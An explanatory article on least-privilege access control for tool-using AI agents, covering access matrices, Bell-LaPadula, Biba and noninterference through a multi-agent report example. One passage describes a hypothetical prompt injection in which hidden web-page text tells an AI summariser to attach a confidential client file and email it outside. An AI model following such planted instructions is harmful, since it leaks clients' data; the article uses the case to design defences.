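# Least-privilege access control for AI agents with delegated permissions

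## What does least privilege mean when an AI agent acts for someone?

Access control is the part of computer security that governs what each user and program may read, change or send. One of its oldest rules is least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access its job requires. Computer scientists wrote down most of the basic ideas in the early 1970s, when many people had begun to share one machine. Lampson (1971) wrote in *Protection* that the original aim was to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users, and that the same reasons applied just as strongly to programs.

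Least privilege also applies to AI agents, a newer kind of program in which a language model is connected to outside software. An agent reads files, sends messages and hands work to other agents on behalf of a person or an organisation, using only access that someone has delegated to it. An administrator can decide how much access to give an ordinary program by finding out what it does. But an agent chooses its actions only after it receives a task, and the text it reads while working can change them.

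### How a tool-using agent works

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to ordinary software called the runtime, which gives the model descriptions of the tools it may use, such as tools for searching mail, reading documents, or fetching web pages. The user states a goal in plain language. The model then generates a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input. The model then generates another call or a final answer based on the updated context.

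Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. The agent searches the mail, retrieves messages and writes a file, though nobody programmed that sequence. Developers created 177,436 tools for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), which covers only public repositories for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of those tools can take actions as well as read data.

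Agents also work in groups. Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm wants to send a short market report to one client, Orchard Ltd. A planner agent reads the firm's confidential records and organises the work. A summariser agent combines material from the records with web pages. A mailer agent sends the result to Orchard. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar workflow, in which an assistant prepares a report from approved records, delegates the review and delivers the result to a designated recipient.

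### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

A *subject* is an active process that requests access, and an *object* is what it reads or changes. The three agents are subjects; the records, the web pages and the firm's mail account are objects. A subject can also be an object for another subject. For example, the summariser is an object when the planner sends it instructions.

A *principal* is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority somebody can state, limit and record. The analyst, the firm and each agent are principals. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principal the unit of accountability, meaning the entity that has to answer when something goes wrong.

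A *permission* is a policy's statement that a subject may perform one operation on one object. *Authority* is broader and includes everything a subject can bring about, directly or through others, with the permissions in force. In *delegation*, one principal grants part of its authority to another. The analyst delegates to the planner, which delegates to the summariser and the mailer. The rule of *attenuation* requires each grant to be no wider than the one it comes from.

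Lampson arranged permissions in a table, the access matrix, with a row for each party that seeks access and a column for each object. A first attempt for the three agents looks like this:

| | Firm's records | Web pages | Firm's mail account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | read | – | – |
| **Summariser** | – | read | – |
| **Mailer** | – | – | send |

An empty cell means no access. Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems seldom store the whole matrix. They can store the entries with each subject, as a list of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each grant access to one object. Or they can store the entries with each object, as an access control list of the subjects that may access it.

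The table has no effect until some component checks requests against it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, calls this component a *reference monitor*. It stands between subjects and objects and compares every request with the recorded permissions. The report sets three conditions: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every access goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the day failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even while doing work for a user. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and testers had repeatedly broken into it. The US government's current catalogue of security controls, which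 CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces, still lists the conditions in nearly the same words.

Saltzer and Schroeder put forward eight design principles, two of which matter most for agents. *Least privilege* requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody asks how a privilege came to be misused. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings to make a designer look twice, and did not claim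 that a sound system must satisfy every one.

### Permission and authority

The planner's row has an empty cell under the mail account, which means the planner has no direct access to that account. But the planner can instruct the mailer, which can send mail. If the mailer sends any text it receives to whatever address comes with it, the empty cell doesn't stop the planner from emailing anyone.

Miller and Shapiro distinguished permission from authority with a similar example in *Paradigm Regained*. Alice has permission to read a system's password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed. Karp (2026) gave a shorter example on a mailing list for capabilities specialists. If you have permission to invoke a service, and the service updates a database in response, you have the authority to make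 that update. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed formal definitions of both terms in a small model programming language.

Authority depends on both the permissions and how the parties in between behave. If a few lines of conventional code in front of the mail account send every message to Orchard's address, whatever the mailer requests, the planner can write only to Orchard instead of to anyone. Its authority has shrunk, although the empty cells in the matrix are still empty.

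Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to set an upper limit on authority. The first considers only permissions and assumes that every program will do the worst they allow. It can reliably show that an outcome is impossible, but otherwise shows only that it might be possible. The second also considers what some of the programs actually do, which gives a tighter limit. This is of little use for language models, because nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to text it hasn't seen. For a chain of agents, the safe approach is therefore to assume the worst the permissions allow, except for ordinary code whose behaviour somebody has checked.

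Given this distinction, Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether least privilege meant least permission or least authority, and they saw an enormous difference between the two. They compared two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might have named, so it runs with all of the user's access to files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The program needs no other files, but an ordinary Unix system still gives it the rest of the user's access, which was their complaint. An agent with a general "read any file" tool is like `cp`, while one that receives the four documents for its task is like `cat`.

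For agents, least privilege should mean least authority. The planner above already satisfies least permission for mail, but that offers no protection if the mailer sends whatever the planner tells it to.

### Prompt injection

The model's context is one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's goal, the tool descriptions and everything the tools have returned. *Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a form of social engineering in which a third party plants malicious instructions in the conversation. Some writers use the term more broadly. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also covers the direct form, in which the user types the malicious text.

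In the Orchard case, one of the web pages might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to append the full client file and send a copy to an outside address. If the summariser's model follows the instruction, it requests the file from the planner, adds it to the draft and passes the extra address to the mailer. The page's author has never accessed the firm's computers and has no permissions there.

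Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but can't be fixed the same way, because a model has no separate slot for untrusted text. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or a date. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison a mistake because a database has a firm line between instructions and data, while a model cannot reliably tell the developer's prompt from other input.

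Training models to ignore every instruction they read would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is supposed to change what an agent does. Similarly, an agent summarising an entry in a project's issue tracker may find that the entry depends on another, and rightly decide to read that one too. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the task. They compare this to software that loads extra code while running, as web pages do. Browsers can handle such code because they can usually identify which address a script came from and can confine it, but current agents have no reliable way to do either.

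*Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (Security Boulevard, 2025) summarises the NCSC's advice as limiting the harm from prompt injection. Little had changed six months later, when Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organisation, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The lack of a complete fix is the strongest practical argument for least privilege in agents, because a firm that cannot guarantee its model will resist an injection can still limit what the model is able to do if one succeeds.

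### What changes for access control

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no developer with a fixed purpose in mind and no finished program to inspect. In their example, a user asks an agent in a web browser to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Least privilege here means that the agent can open the page for issue 745 and write in its comment box, but cannot access anything else on the site or in the user's browser session. No one could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent's context may contain text from strangers. Wiping the context is safe but discards useful work.

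The permissions an agent needs depend on how it does a task as well as on the task itself. In Zhou and Zhang's workflow, the assistant can process the records on the firm's own machines or use a hosted service. Both methods produce the same report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another company. An agent can therefore complete its task and still exceed what the user allowed.

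Because instructions and data share one context, a tool call is also weak evidence of what the user wants. Zhou and Zhang separate information that may inform a decision from information that may authorise one. A trusted company directory can supply Orchard's email address, and a retrieved document can supply facts for the report, but neither can authorise a further disclosure, however firmly it is worded. The model cannot be relied on to enforce this distinction by itself. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can keep trying to find one in the other 1%. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to make the final check.

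Using an agent can also separate roles that one person holds when acting by hand. Someone who deletes a file directly wants the deletion, chooses the command and holds the account. Surapani and colleagues note that with agents, the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. In the Orchard case, the analyst wanted the report, the planner chose when to send it, and the mailer's runtime holds the password. The mail server accepts the message because the password is valid. A program misled into using its own authority for someone who lacks it is a *confused deputy*, and an agent with a stored password can easily become one. For Surapani and colleagues, a valid credential is therefore not enough. The check at each tool call has to establish whether the right principal authorised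 this particular action for this task, and whether the content that prompted the action was allowed to do so.

### What the analyst meant to allow

The analyst typed one sentence, something like "send Orchard a summary of where their market is going". Spelled out, and within the firm's own rules, the intention was roughly this:

- The planner may read the records of the Orchard project. It may not read other clients' records or change anything.
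- The summariser may use the extracts that the planner gives it and may read public web pages. It may not put anything from the records into a request to a website.
- The mailer may send one message, containing the finished summary, to Orchard's address.
- Findings from the records may appear in the summary. The records themselves and the firm's internal notes may not.
- Web pages may supply facts. They may not determine who receives the message, which records the agents read or what else they send.

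The grant also expires once the message is sent, or earlier if the analyst cancels the job. A message still queued when the job is cancelled should not be sent.

A finer matrix can express much of this. The firm can split the records column by project and replace "send" with "send to Orchard". The conditions on findings and web pages are harder to express, because they concern what happens to text after a permitted read. For example, the planner has permission to read the records. It passes extracts to the summariser, which passes a draft to the mailer. The mailer then has any record contents left in the draft, even though it has no permission to read the records.

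## How does the Bell-LaPadula model stop leaks, and what does it let trusted subjects do?

An access matrix limits which files a program may open, but it doesn't control what the program does with their contents. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when people with different security clearances began to share mainframe computers. In a series of reports between 1973 and 1976, D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research company MITRE developed a mathematical model to address it. Their model became the most influential early formal model of computer security.

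### Hidden code

A government checks an official's background before granting a Secret clearance, so it has some reason to trust that person not to copy a Secret document onto unmarked paper. Inside a computer, programs do the reading and writing, and nobody vets them this way. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) therefore takes running programs as its subjects and treats them as stand-ins for the users.

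*Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, describes the attack that the model was meant to stop. An uncleared user writes a program with hidden code in it and leaves it where an administrator with a Secret clearance might run it. Once running, the program has the administrator's access, so it can copy Secret files into an unclassified file, which its author collects later. An enemy agent working at a software company could hide similar code in a commercial product, and a bug could leak files in the same way.

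The administrator in this story has done nothing wrong, and the access matrix may permit every read and write, so the protection can't depend on what users or their programs choose to do. *Mandatory* access control consists of rules that the system enforces regardless of those choices, unlike *discretionary* permissions, which users can grant for their own files. An agent that follows an injected instruction is in much the same position as the administrator's program.

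### Labels, dominance and joins

In the model, every subject and every object has a label with two parts. The first is a level from an ordered list, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The second is a set of categories, which are the subjects or projects that a reader must have a need to know about. Label A *dominates* label B, written A ≥ B, when

level(A) ≥ level(B) and categories(A) ⊇ categories(B).

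For example, (Secret, {NATO, Nuclear}) dominates (Confidential, {NATO}), because its level is higher and it includes the other label's only category. In some pairs of labels, neither dominates the other. Knowles (1985), in *A Discussion Of Formal Models*, gives the example of (Top Secret, {NATO}) and (Secret, {NATO, Nuclear}). Someone with the first label can't read a document with the second, because they lack the Nuclear category.

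Output that combines data from two sources needs the protection of both. The *join* of two labels is the lowest label that dominates them both. It has the higher of the two levels and all the categories from either label. The join of Knowles's two labels is (Top Secret, {NATO, Nuclear}). Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gives an example with only categories. In a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, a text based on medical and financial records may go only into files marked for both.

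A set of labels is a *lattice* if every two labels have a join and a highest label that both dominate. Denning argued that any consistent policy about where information may flow has this structure, or can be given it without loss. Part of the argument is that if data may move from A to B and from B to C, the policy must also let it move from A to C, because a program could get it there in two moves anyway. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) treats Denning's axioms as the theoretical foundation for Bell-LaPadula and similar models.

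### The three properties

The model records which accesses are open at each moment. *Read* access lets a subject observe an object but not alter it, *append* access lets the subject alter the object but not observe it, and *write* access allows both.

Each subject has a clearance, which is the highest label at which it may work, and a current level, which is the label at which it is working now. The clearance must always dominate the current level. For example, an official with a Secret clearance might work at Unclassified while drafting a public notice.

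A state of the system is secure if every open access satisfies three properties. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the first two in modern notation. For a subject s and an object o, they come to this:

- Simple security property: if s can observe o, then clearance(s) ≥ label(o).
- Star property, for every untrusted s: if s can observe o, then current(s) ≥ label(o), and if s can alter o, then label(o) ≥ current(s).
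- Discretionary property: if s has access to o in mode x, then the access matrix lists x in the cell for s and o.

The simple security property is usually called "no read up", and the star property is usually called "no write down". For an untrusted subject, the star property already implies the simple security property, because the subject's clearance dominates its current level. The simple security property therefore matters only for trusted subjects.

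*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a later report in the same series, explained the reason for the star property. A program that has a Secret file open for reading and an unclassified file open for writing might copy the first into the second. The label on the unclassified file would then be wrong, and the system could no longer protect the contents. The rule therefore forbids having both files open in this way, so nobody has to detect the copying. The report also introduced the current level, which let the system check each newly requested file with a single comparison instead of comparing it with every file the subject already had open.

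The star property also stops leaks that don't involve copying. Denning gives the example of the instruction `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts out nonzero. Anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. Under the star property, a program that is reading a secret a can't have a public b open for writing, whatever it computes. This is useful for language models, because nobody can reliably trace how one part of a model's input affected its output.

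### Four requests

Suppose the consulting firm in the Orchard example uses two levels, Public and Confidential, and one category for each client. It also has a second client, Larch Ltd. The planner agent's clearance and current level are both (Confidential, {Orchard}). If the access matrix permits all four of the requests below, the labels decide the outcome:

| Request | Object's label | Decision | Reason |
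|---|---|---|---|
| Read an Orchard record | (Confidential, {Orchard}) | Allow | The planner's label dominates the record's |
| Read a Larch record | (Confidential, {Larch}) | Refuse | The planner lacks the Larch category |
| Write to the draft summary | (Confidential, {Orchard}) | Allow | The two labels are equal |
| Write to a public web form | (Public, { }) | Refuse | The form's label does not dominate the planner's |

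The planner may read public material, but fetching a web page sends a request to somebody else's server, and that request can contain text from the records. The firm should therefore treat a fetch by the planner as a write to a public object and refuse it. A separate agent working at Public, with no access to the records, can do the web research and pass its findings up. This enforces the analyst's rule that nothing from the records may appear in a request to a website.

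### The Basic Security Theorem

The three properties describe a single moment, but programs keep opening and closing files. Bell and LaPadula called a system secure if every state it can reach from its starting state is secure. Their Basic Security Theorem gives the conditions for this:

1. The starting state is secure.
2. No step adds an access that would violate one of the properties in the new state.
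3. Every step removes any existing access that would violate one of the properties in the new state, for example because a label has changed.

The proof is by induction. The starting state is secure by the first condition, which is easy to meet in practice because a system can start with no files open. Suppose the system is secure after some number of steps, and consider one more. Every access in the new state is either new or left over from before. The second condition covers the new ones and the third covers the rest, so the new state is secure too. The same argument applies to every later step.

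Bell and LaPadula applied the result to eleven rules modelled on Multics, an operating system of the time. The rule for opening a file to read compares the labels before it adds the access. The rule for closing a file checks nothing, because removing an access can't violate any of the properties. A reference monitor built this way has to check only the next state, not how the system reached it.

The theorem is about the record of open accesses, so it is useful only if the machine enforces that record. Rushby calls this the Object Monitor Assumption and notes that Bell and LaPadula never stated it. The assumption means, among other things, that what a program writes can depend only on objects the record allows it to observe.

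### Trusted subjects

The rule against writing down also blocks the job the analyst asked for. The summary contains findings from confidential records and has to leave the firm by email. If outgoing mail is labeled Public, no agent working at Confidential can send the summary.

Ordinary computer systems have the same difficulty. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for a printer, may handle Secret documents and must also update an unclassified log of finished jobs. The purpose of a downgrader is *declassification*, moving documents to a lower label after an authorised person has approved their release.

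The first version of the star property applied to every subject. In 1974 Bell pointed out that some subjects would never mix information from different levels, and he exempted them. The 1976 report, which combined the earlier work into one model, kept the exemption. It divides subjects into trusted and untrusted, and applies the star property only to the untrusted ones.

A trusted subject still has to obey the other two properties. In Knowles's account, a trusted subject that asks to read a file must have a high enough clearance and an entry in the access matrix, but its current level doesn't matter. If it asks to append to a file, the system checks the matrix and ignores the labels. A trusted subject with a Secret clearance can therefore read a Secret file and append the contents to an unclassified one. It can also lower the label on a file.

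Bell allowed the exemption only if somebody first demonstrated that the subject would not cause the kind of leak that the star property prevents. What the reviewer has to show depends on the subject's job. For the spooler, it is that nothing in a Secret document affects what goes into the unclassified log. The downgrader is supposed to release the contents of documents, so the reviewer instead has to show that it releases exactly what an authorised person approved.

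The model includes neither of these checks. It contains a list of trusted subjects, and the mathematics holds however they were chosen. If an administrator put every subject on the list, the star property would apply to nobody and the theorem would still be true. The model also doesn't limit what several trusted subjects could release together by passing information from one to the next. Later researchers tried to fill part of the gap. For example, *A Security Domain Model for Implementing Trusted Subject Behaviors*, by Shaffer, Auguston and colleagues, formally defines trusted behaviour in terms of how information and control flow through a program.

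Even an honest trusted subject can cause a leak. Rushby describes a trusted program copying from one file to another, both with the same low label. During the copying, a second program raises the source file's label, which the rules allow, and then writes secret material into that file. The trusted program keeps copying, so the secret material ends up in the file with the low label. Whoever approved the trusted program may have checked it carefully and still not considered that a label could change while it was running. Rushby's remedy is to forbid changing a file's label while any subject has the file open.

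For the Orchard job, some component must be trusted to send confidential findings out of the firm. A language model can't meet Bell's condition, so the exemption should go to the conventional code that sends every message to Orchard's address. That code would also need to check that the analyst has approved the exact text of the summary. The mailer agent can then prepare the message without being trusted.

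### System Z

Some people in the field took the Basic Security Theorem as evidence that Bell and LaPadula had defined security correctly. McLean's *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987) showed that it was no such thing, using an imaginary computer called System Z. System Z starts in a secure state and can do only one thing. When any subject asks for any kind of access to any object, the system

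1. lowers the label of every subject and every object to the lowest level,
2. adds the requested permission to the access matrix, and
3. opens the object.

The new state satisfies all three properties because every label is now the same, so every label dominates every other, and the matrix lists the access. The starting state was secure and every step leads to another secure state, so System Z counts as secure under the theorem, even though anyone who asks for a Top Secret file gets it.

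McLean traced the problem to the theorem's rule that a step is safe if it leads to a secure state. Proving the theorem therefore can't reveal a fault in the definition of a secure state. He had already proved a matching theorem for a model with the star property reversed, in which subjects could move information only from higher labels to lower ones. Rushby notes that one can prove the same kind of theorem for any property that can be checked from a single state.

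McLean proposed rules for the steps themselves. Under his definition, a single step may not both open a file and change labels or permissions. System Z does all of this at once, so it violates this rule. But McLean admitted that his definition was too relaxed, because it still let a system lower the label on a file whenever nobody had the file open. A slower System Z could lower the labels first and open the files later. He suspected that no single definition of security would suit every system, and suggested working out a separate one for each application.

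### Bell's reply and tranquility

In *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* (1988), Bell accepted that System Z satisfies the model but denied that this was a flaw. He compared the model to Newton's theory of gravitation, which leaves out many things but is still useful for the problems it was made for. He and LaPadula had likewise chosen three aspects of security to study, without claiming there were no others. On this view, the theorem shows only that a system can maintain the three properties by checking one step at a time, and was never meant to justify the definition.

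Bell also argued that a step like System Z's is sometimes what a designer wants. He described a computer that forward observers carry on their backs. If the enemy is about to capture them, the machine overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files as unclassified. The model doesn't represent the overwriting, only the sudden relabelling of every file. A general ban on such steps would therefore rule out a sensible safety feature.

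A designer who doesn't want this can restrict label changes with a rule called *tranquility*, of which Bell distinguished two versions. Under strong tranquility, the labels on objects never change after the system starts. Under weak tranquility, they change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly asks. Strong tranquility excludes System Z, and so does weak tranquility if ordinary users don't have that authority.

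McLean had anticipated this answer. He pointed out that the 1976 report doesn't mention tranquility, and that one of its eleven rules is for changing the labels on objects. Bell replied that the principle was in the first report, from 1973. Both described the documents correctly. According to Knowles, the 1976 rule requires the subject to have the authority to change the label, but the report never defines who has that authority.

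A subject can also leak data by lowering its current level. Knowles describes a program that reads a Secret file into its memory, closes the file, lowers its own level to Unclassified and writes the memory to an unclassified file. No two open files ever conflict, so every state is secure according to the model. To stop this, the system has to either forbid level changes or label the program's memory and check it at each change. The system Knowles proposed required ordinary users to log out and back in to change level. Even clearing the memory may not be enough, since Rushby reports that a program can record a secret in its choice of which lower-level files to keep open, then read it back after lowering its level.

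An AI agent's context is memory of this kind. Once the planner has read the Orchard records, their text stays in its context even after it closes them. To use the planner for public work afterwards, the firm has to start a new session with an empty context.

Neither side disputed that System Z satisfies the definition, or that the theorem can't show the definition is adequate. Bell and McLean continued to disagree about whether that made the model inadequate or merely incomplete. Either way, system builders gain little from proving the three properties unless they also have a separate rule for who may change labels and when. McLean noted that the US Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria had described the star property as sufficient to stop hidden code from leaking secrets, but System Z shows that it isn't.

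### Biba's model for integrity

The Bell-LaPadula model protects only secrecy. It lets a program working at Public append text to a Confidential file because this reveals nothing, even though the text could be false or malicious. It also lets an agent with a high clearance read a public web page, although this is how a prompt injection gets in.

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, dealt with this problem in the 1970s. Anderson and colleagues describe Biba's model as built on the same framework but concerned with integrity, which here means how far one can trust data not to be wrong or tampered with. Each subject and object has an integrity label, and the two rules run in the opposite direction:

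| | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| s may observe o if | secrecy(s) ≥ secrecy(o) | integrity(o) ≥ integrity(s) |
| s may alter o if | secrecy(o) ≥ secrecy(s) | integrity(s) ≥ integrity(o) |
| Authorised exception | declassification | endorsement |

Under Biba's rules, a highly trusted subject can't read untrusted data, and an untrusted subject can't alter highly trusted data. Biba also described a more flexible version, in which a subject may read less trusted data, but its integrity label then drops to match that data's. This version suits agents better because many of them need to read web pages and email from strangers.

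The two labels are separate, and the Orchard job needs both. The firm's records are confidential and trusted, while web pages are public and untrusted. When the summariser combines them, its draft is confidential because of the records and untrusted because of the web pages. Even if those labels could follow the text through a language model, the draft could not go straight into an email to a client under either set of rules. Somebody has to approve the release of the confidential findings (declassification) and accept that text influenced by strangers may go out in the firm's name (*endorsement*). Orchard's address needs no endorsement if the sending program takes it from the firm's directory and ignores any address in the draft.

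## What can leak through a chain of trusted intermediaries?

Suppose an organisation stores reports at three levels, Secret, Confidential and Unclassified. It has two trusted subjects, programs that the star property doesn't bind. One may move a report from Secret to Confidential after removing the names of informants. The other may move a report from Confidential to Unclassified after removing the names of staff. Somebody has reviewed each program and found that it works as intended. But once the first program has moved a report to Confidential, the second can move it to Unclassified. Neither program may take a report from Secret to Unclassified alone, and perhaps nobody approved their doing so together. The second program's reviewer may have assumed that nothing in a Confidential file had ever been Secret.

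*Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) describes a pair of downgraders like this as typical. Groups of AI agents have the same weakness because they message each other and share memory. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a value that one agent discloses can reach others purely because of how a developer connected them, whether or not the first disclosure was appropriate.

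### Following every path

One way to find such combinations is to list every direct route that data can take and then follow the paths. The *transitive closure* of a set of routes adds a route from A to C wherever some path leads from A to C. Logrippo (2025), in *Security theory for data flow and access control*, calls a direct route a channel and turns any set of channels into labels:

1. Take the transitive closure of the channels.
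2. Group together any parties that can each reach the other. The same data can get to all of them, so they count as one.
3. Label each group with the names of all the parties whose data can reach it, including its own members.

The groups form a partial order, because step 2 would have merged any two groups that could reach each other. Data can get from x to y exactly when y's label includes everything in x's label.

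Suppose a separate researcher agent in the Orchard job fetches the web pages and passes its findings to the summariser. The planner sends extracts to the summariser, which can ask for more, so data can move both ways between them. Data can also move both ways between the researcher and the web, because a fetch sends a request.

| Group | Data that can reach it |
|---|---|
| Firm's records | records |
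| Web pages, researcher | web pages, researcher |
| Planner, summariser | records, web pages, researcher, planner, summariser |
| Mailer | all of the above, mailer |
| Orchard | all of the above, Orchard |

Suppose the planner tells the researcher what to look up. That adds one channel, and the planner, summariser, researcher and web pages merge into a single group. The records can now reach the web inside a search term. To prevent this, the analyst would have to write the search terms without using the records. The calculation is fast enough to repeat whenever somebody adds a channel. *The order-theoretical foundation for data flow security* (Logrippo, 2024) gives algorithms whose slowest step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parties. The paper assumes the channels stay fixed, but subjects that can pass on permissions can also create new ones.

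Logrippo disagrees with Denning about whether labels should form a lattice. In one of Logrippo's examples, a company has two analysis centres that may not see each other's results. A lattice must include a join of the two centres' labels, which would let its holder see both sets of results. Such a label does no harm if nobody holds it, so the objection is more about needless complication than about leaks.

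A more serious limitation for the Orchard job is that the closure contains the same route from the records to Orchard whether the data pass through the trusted sending program or go straight there. Logrippo addresses this by splitting a trusted party in two. In the company example, a trusted program compiles statistics from one centre's sales data and hands the statistics to a separate part of the centre, where a second flow begins with new labels. In the model, the sales data then never reach the people who get the statistics, but this is correct only if the program removes everything it should.

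### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed *noninterference*, a definition of security under which one party's actions make no difference to what another party observes. The definition does not refer to files or labels. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) states it for a machine that starts in a fixed state and carries out a sequence of actions. Each action produces an output and may change the state. Every action a belongs to a party, written dom(a). The policy is a list of arrows, where u → v means that u may influence v. Every party may influence itself.

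The function *purge* takes a sequence of actions and deletes those of every party that may not influence v. If α stands for the rest of the sequence after the action a, then

purge(empty, v) = empty

purge(a·α, v) = a·purge(α, v) if dom(a) → v, and purge(α, v) otherwise.

The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every further action a,

output of a after α = output of a after purge(α, dom(a)).

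Suppose the policy has one arrow, Low → High. High writes a file, Low saves a note, and High deletes the file. The purged sequence for Low contains only Low's action, saving the note. Any action Low takes next must produce the same output after the full sequence as after the purged one.

System Z, the imaginary computer that satisfied Bell and LaPadula's definition of security, fails noninterference because Low can open a file after High writes to it and see what High wrote. Rushby considered it an advantage that noninterference states a policy without requiring a particular mechanism to enforce it.

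### Why the definition fails for a downgrader

Suppose the policy is High → Downgrader → Low. High writes a report (h) and the downgrader releases it (d). Purging the sequence h, d for Low deletes h, because the policy has no arrow from High to Low. Low must therefore see the same thing whether or not High wrote anything, so the downgrader cannot release any of High's data. Adding an arrow from High to Low doesn't solve the problem, because High could then send Low anything without using the downgrader.

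Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes around it through a bypass because the network has to read the address. The plaintext side therefore influences the network side, and the designer wants to require that it do so only through the encryption unit and the bypass.

Labels can't express this requirement because the downgrader's policy is not transitive. Rushby proved that a policy is transitive exactly when it is multilevel, meaning that it can be described by giving each party a label from a partial order. Every multilevel policy is transitive because dominance between labels is transitive. To prove the converse, Rushby grouped parties that may influence each other and used the groups as labels, as Logrippo later did with channels. Because no suitable label exists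 for trusted subjects, the Bell-LaPadula model had to exempt them from the star property.

### Keeping the actions that had a permitted route

Haigh and Young solved the problem in 1987 by deleting fewer actions. An action by High should stay in the sequence if the downgrader acts later, because the downgrader may have passed on its effects. Rushby made this precise with a function called *sources*, which gives the parties that could have influenced u through the actions in a sequence:

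sources(empty, u) = {u}

sources(a·α, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)} if dom(a) → v for some v in sources(α, u), and sources(α, u) otherwise.

The function *ipurge*, short for intransitive purge, then keeps an action only if the party behind it is among the sources at that point:

ipurge(empty, u) = empty

ipurge(a·α, u) = a·ipurge(α, u) if dom(a) is in sources(a·α, u), and ipurge(α, u) otherwise.

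The definition of security is the same as before, with ipurge in place of purge. The two functions give the same result for a transitive policy.

These are easiest to work out backwards from the end of the sequence, starting with the set {Low}. In the sequence h, d, High acts before the downgrader. The last action is d, and the downgrader has an arrow to Low, so d stays and the set becomes {Low, Downgrader}. High has an arrow to the downgrader, which is now in the set, so h stays too, and Low may learn about h.

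In the sequence d, h, the last action is h, and the set is still {Low}. High has no arrow to Low, so ipurge deletes h. The downgrader's action d stays. Low may learn that the downgrader acted, but nothing about what High did afterwards.

For the Orchard job, d is the sending program's release of the approved summary. If the program emails the text, later changes to the firm's draft don't affect what Orchard sees. If it emails a link to the live document, Orchard sees every later edit, and the system is insecure under this definition even though the analyst approved the release.

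### Two intermediaries in a row

In the opening example, the first program writes to a file that the second reads, so the policy is High → D1 → D2 → Low. High is the Secret level, Low is the Unclassified level, and d1 and d2 are the programs' actions.

| Sequence | What ipurge keeps for Low |
|---|---|
| h, d1, d2 | h, d1, d2 |
| h, d2, d1 | d2 |
| d1, h, d2 | d1, d2 |

In the second row, D2 acts before D1 has passed anything on. Working backwards, we remove d1 because D1 has no arrow to Low, keep d2, and remove h because High has no arrow to D2. In the third row, High acts too late for D1 to pass on the result. High may influence Low only if D1 and then D2 act after it.

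The first row also means that this definition permits the combined exemptions, because it treats every path of arrows as approved from end to end. To forbid the combination, a designer needs a stricter property called *nontransitive noninterference*. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who is willing to share information with Bob but not with the people Bob shares with. In a program that satisfies the property, the final value of each variable depends only on the starting values of variables whose labels have a direct arrow to that variable's label. Zhang describes rules for checking programs and uses the verification tool Dafny to prove that every program the rules accept has this property. The proof covers a small programming language and ignores anything an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

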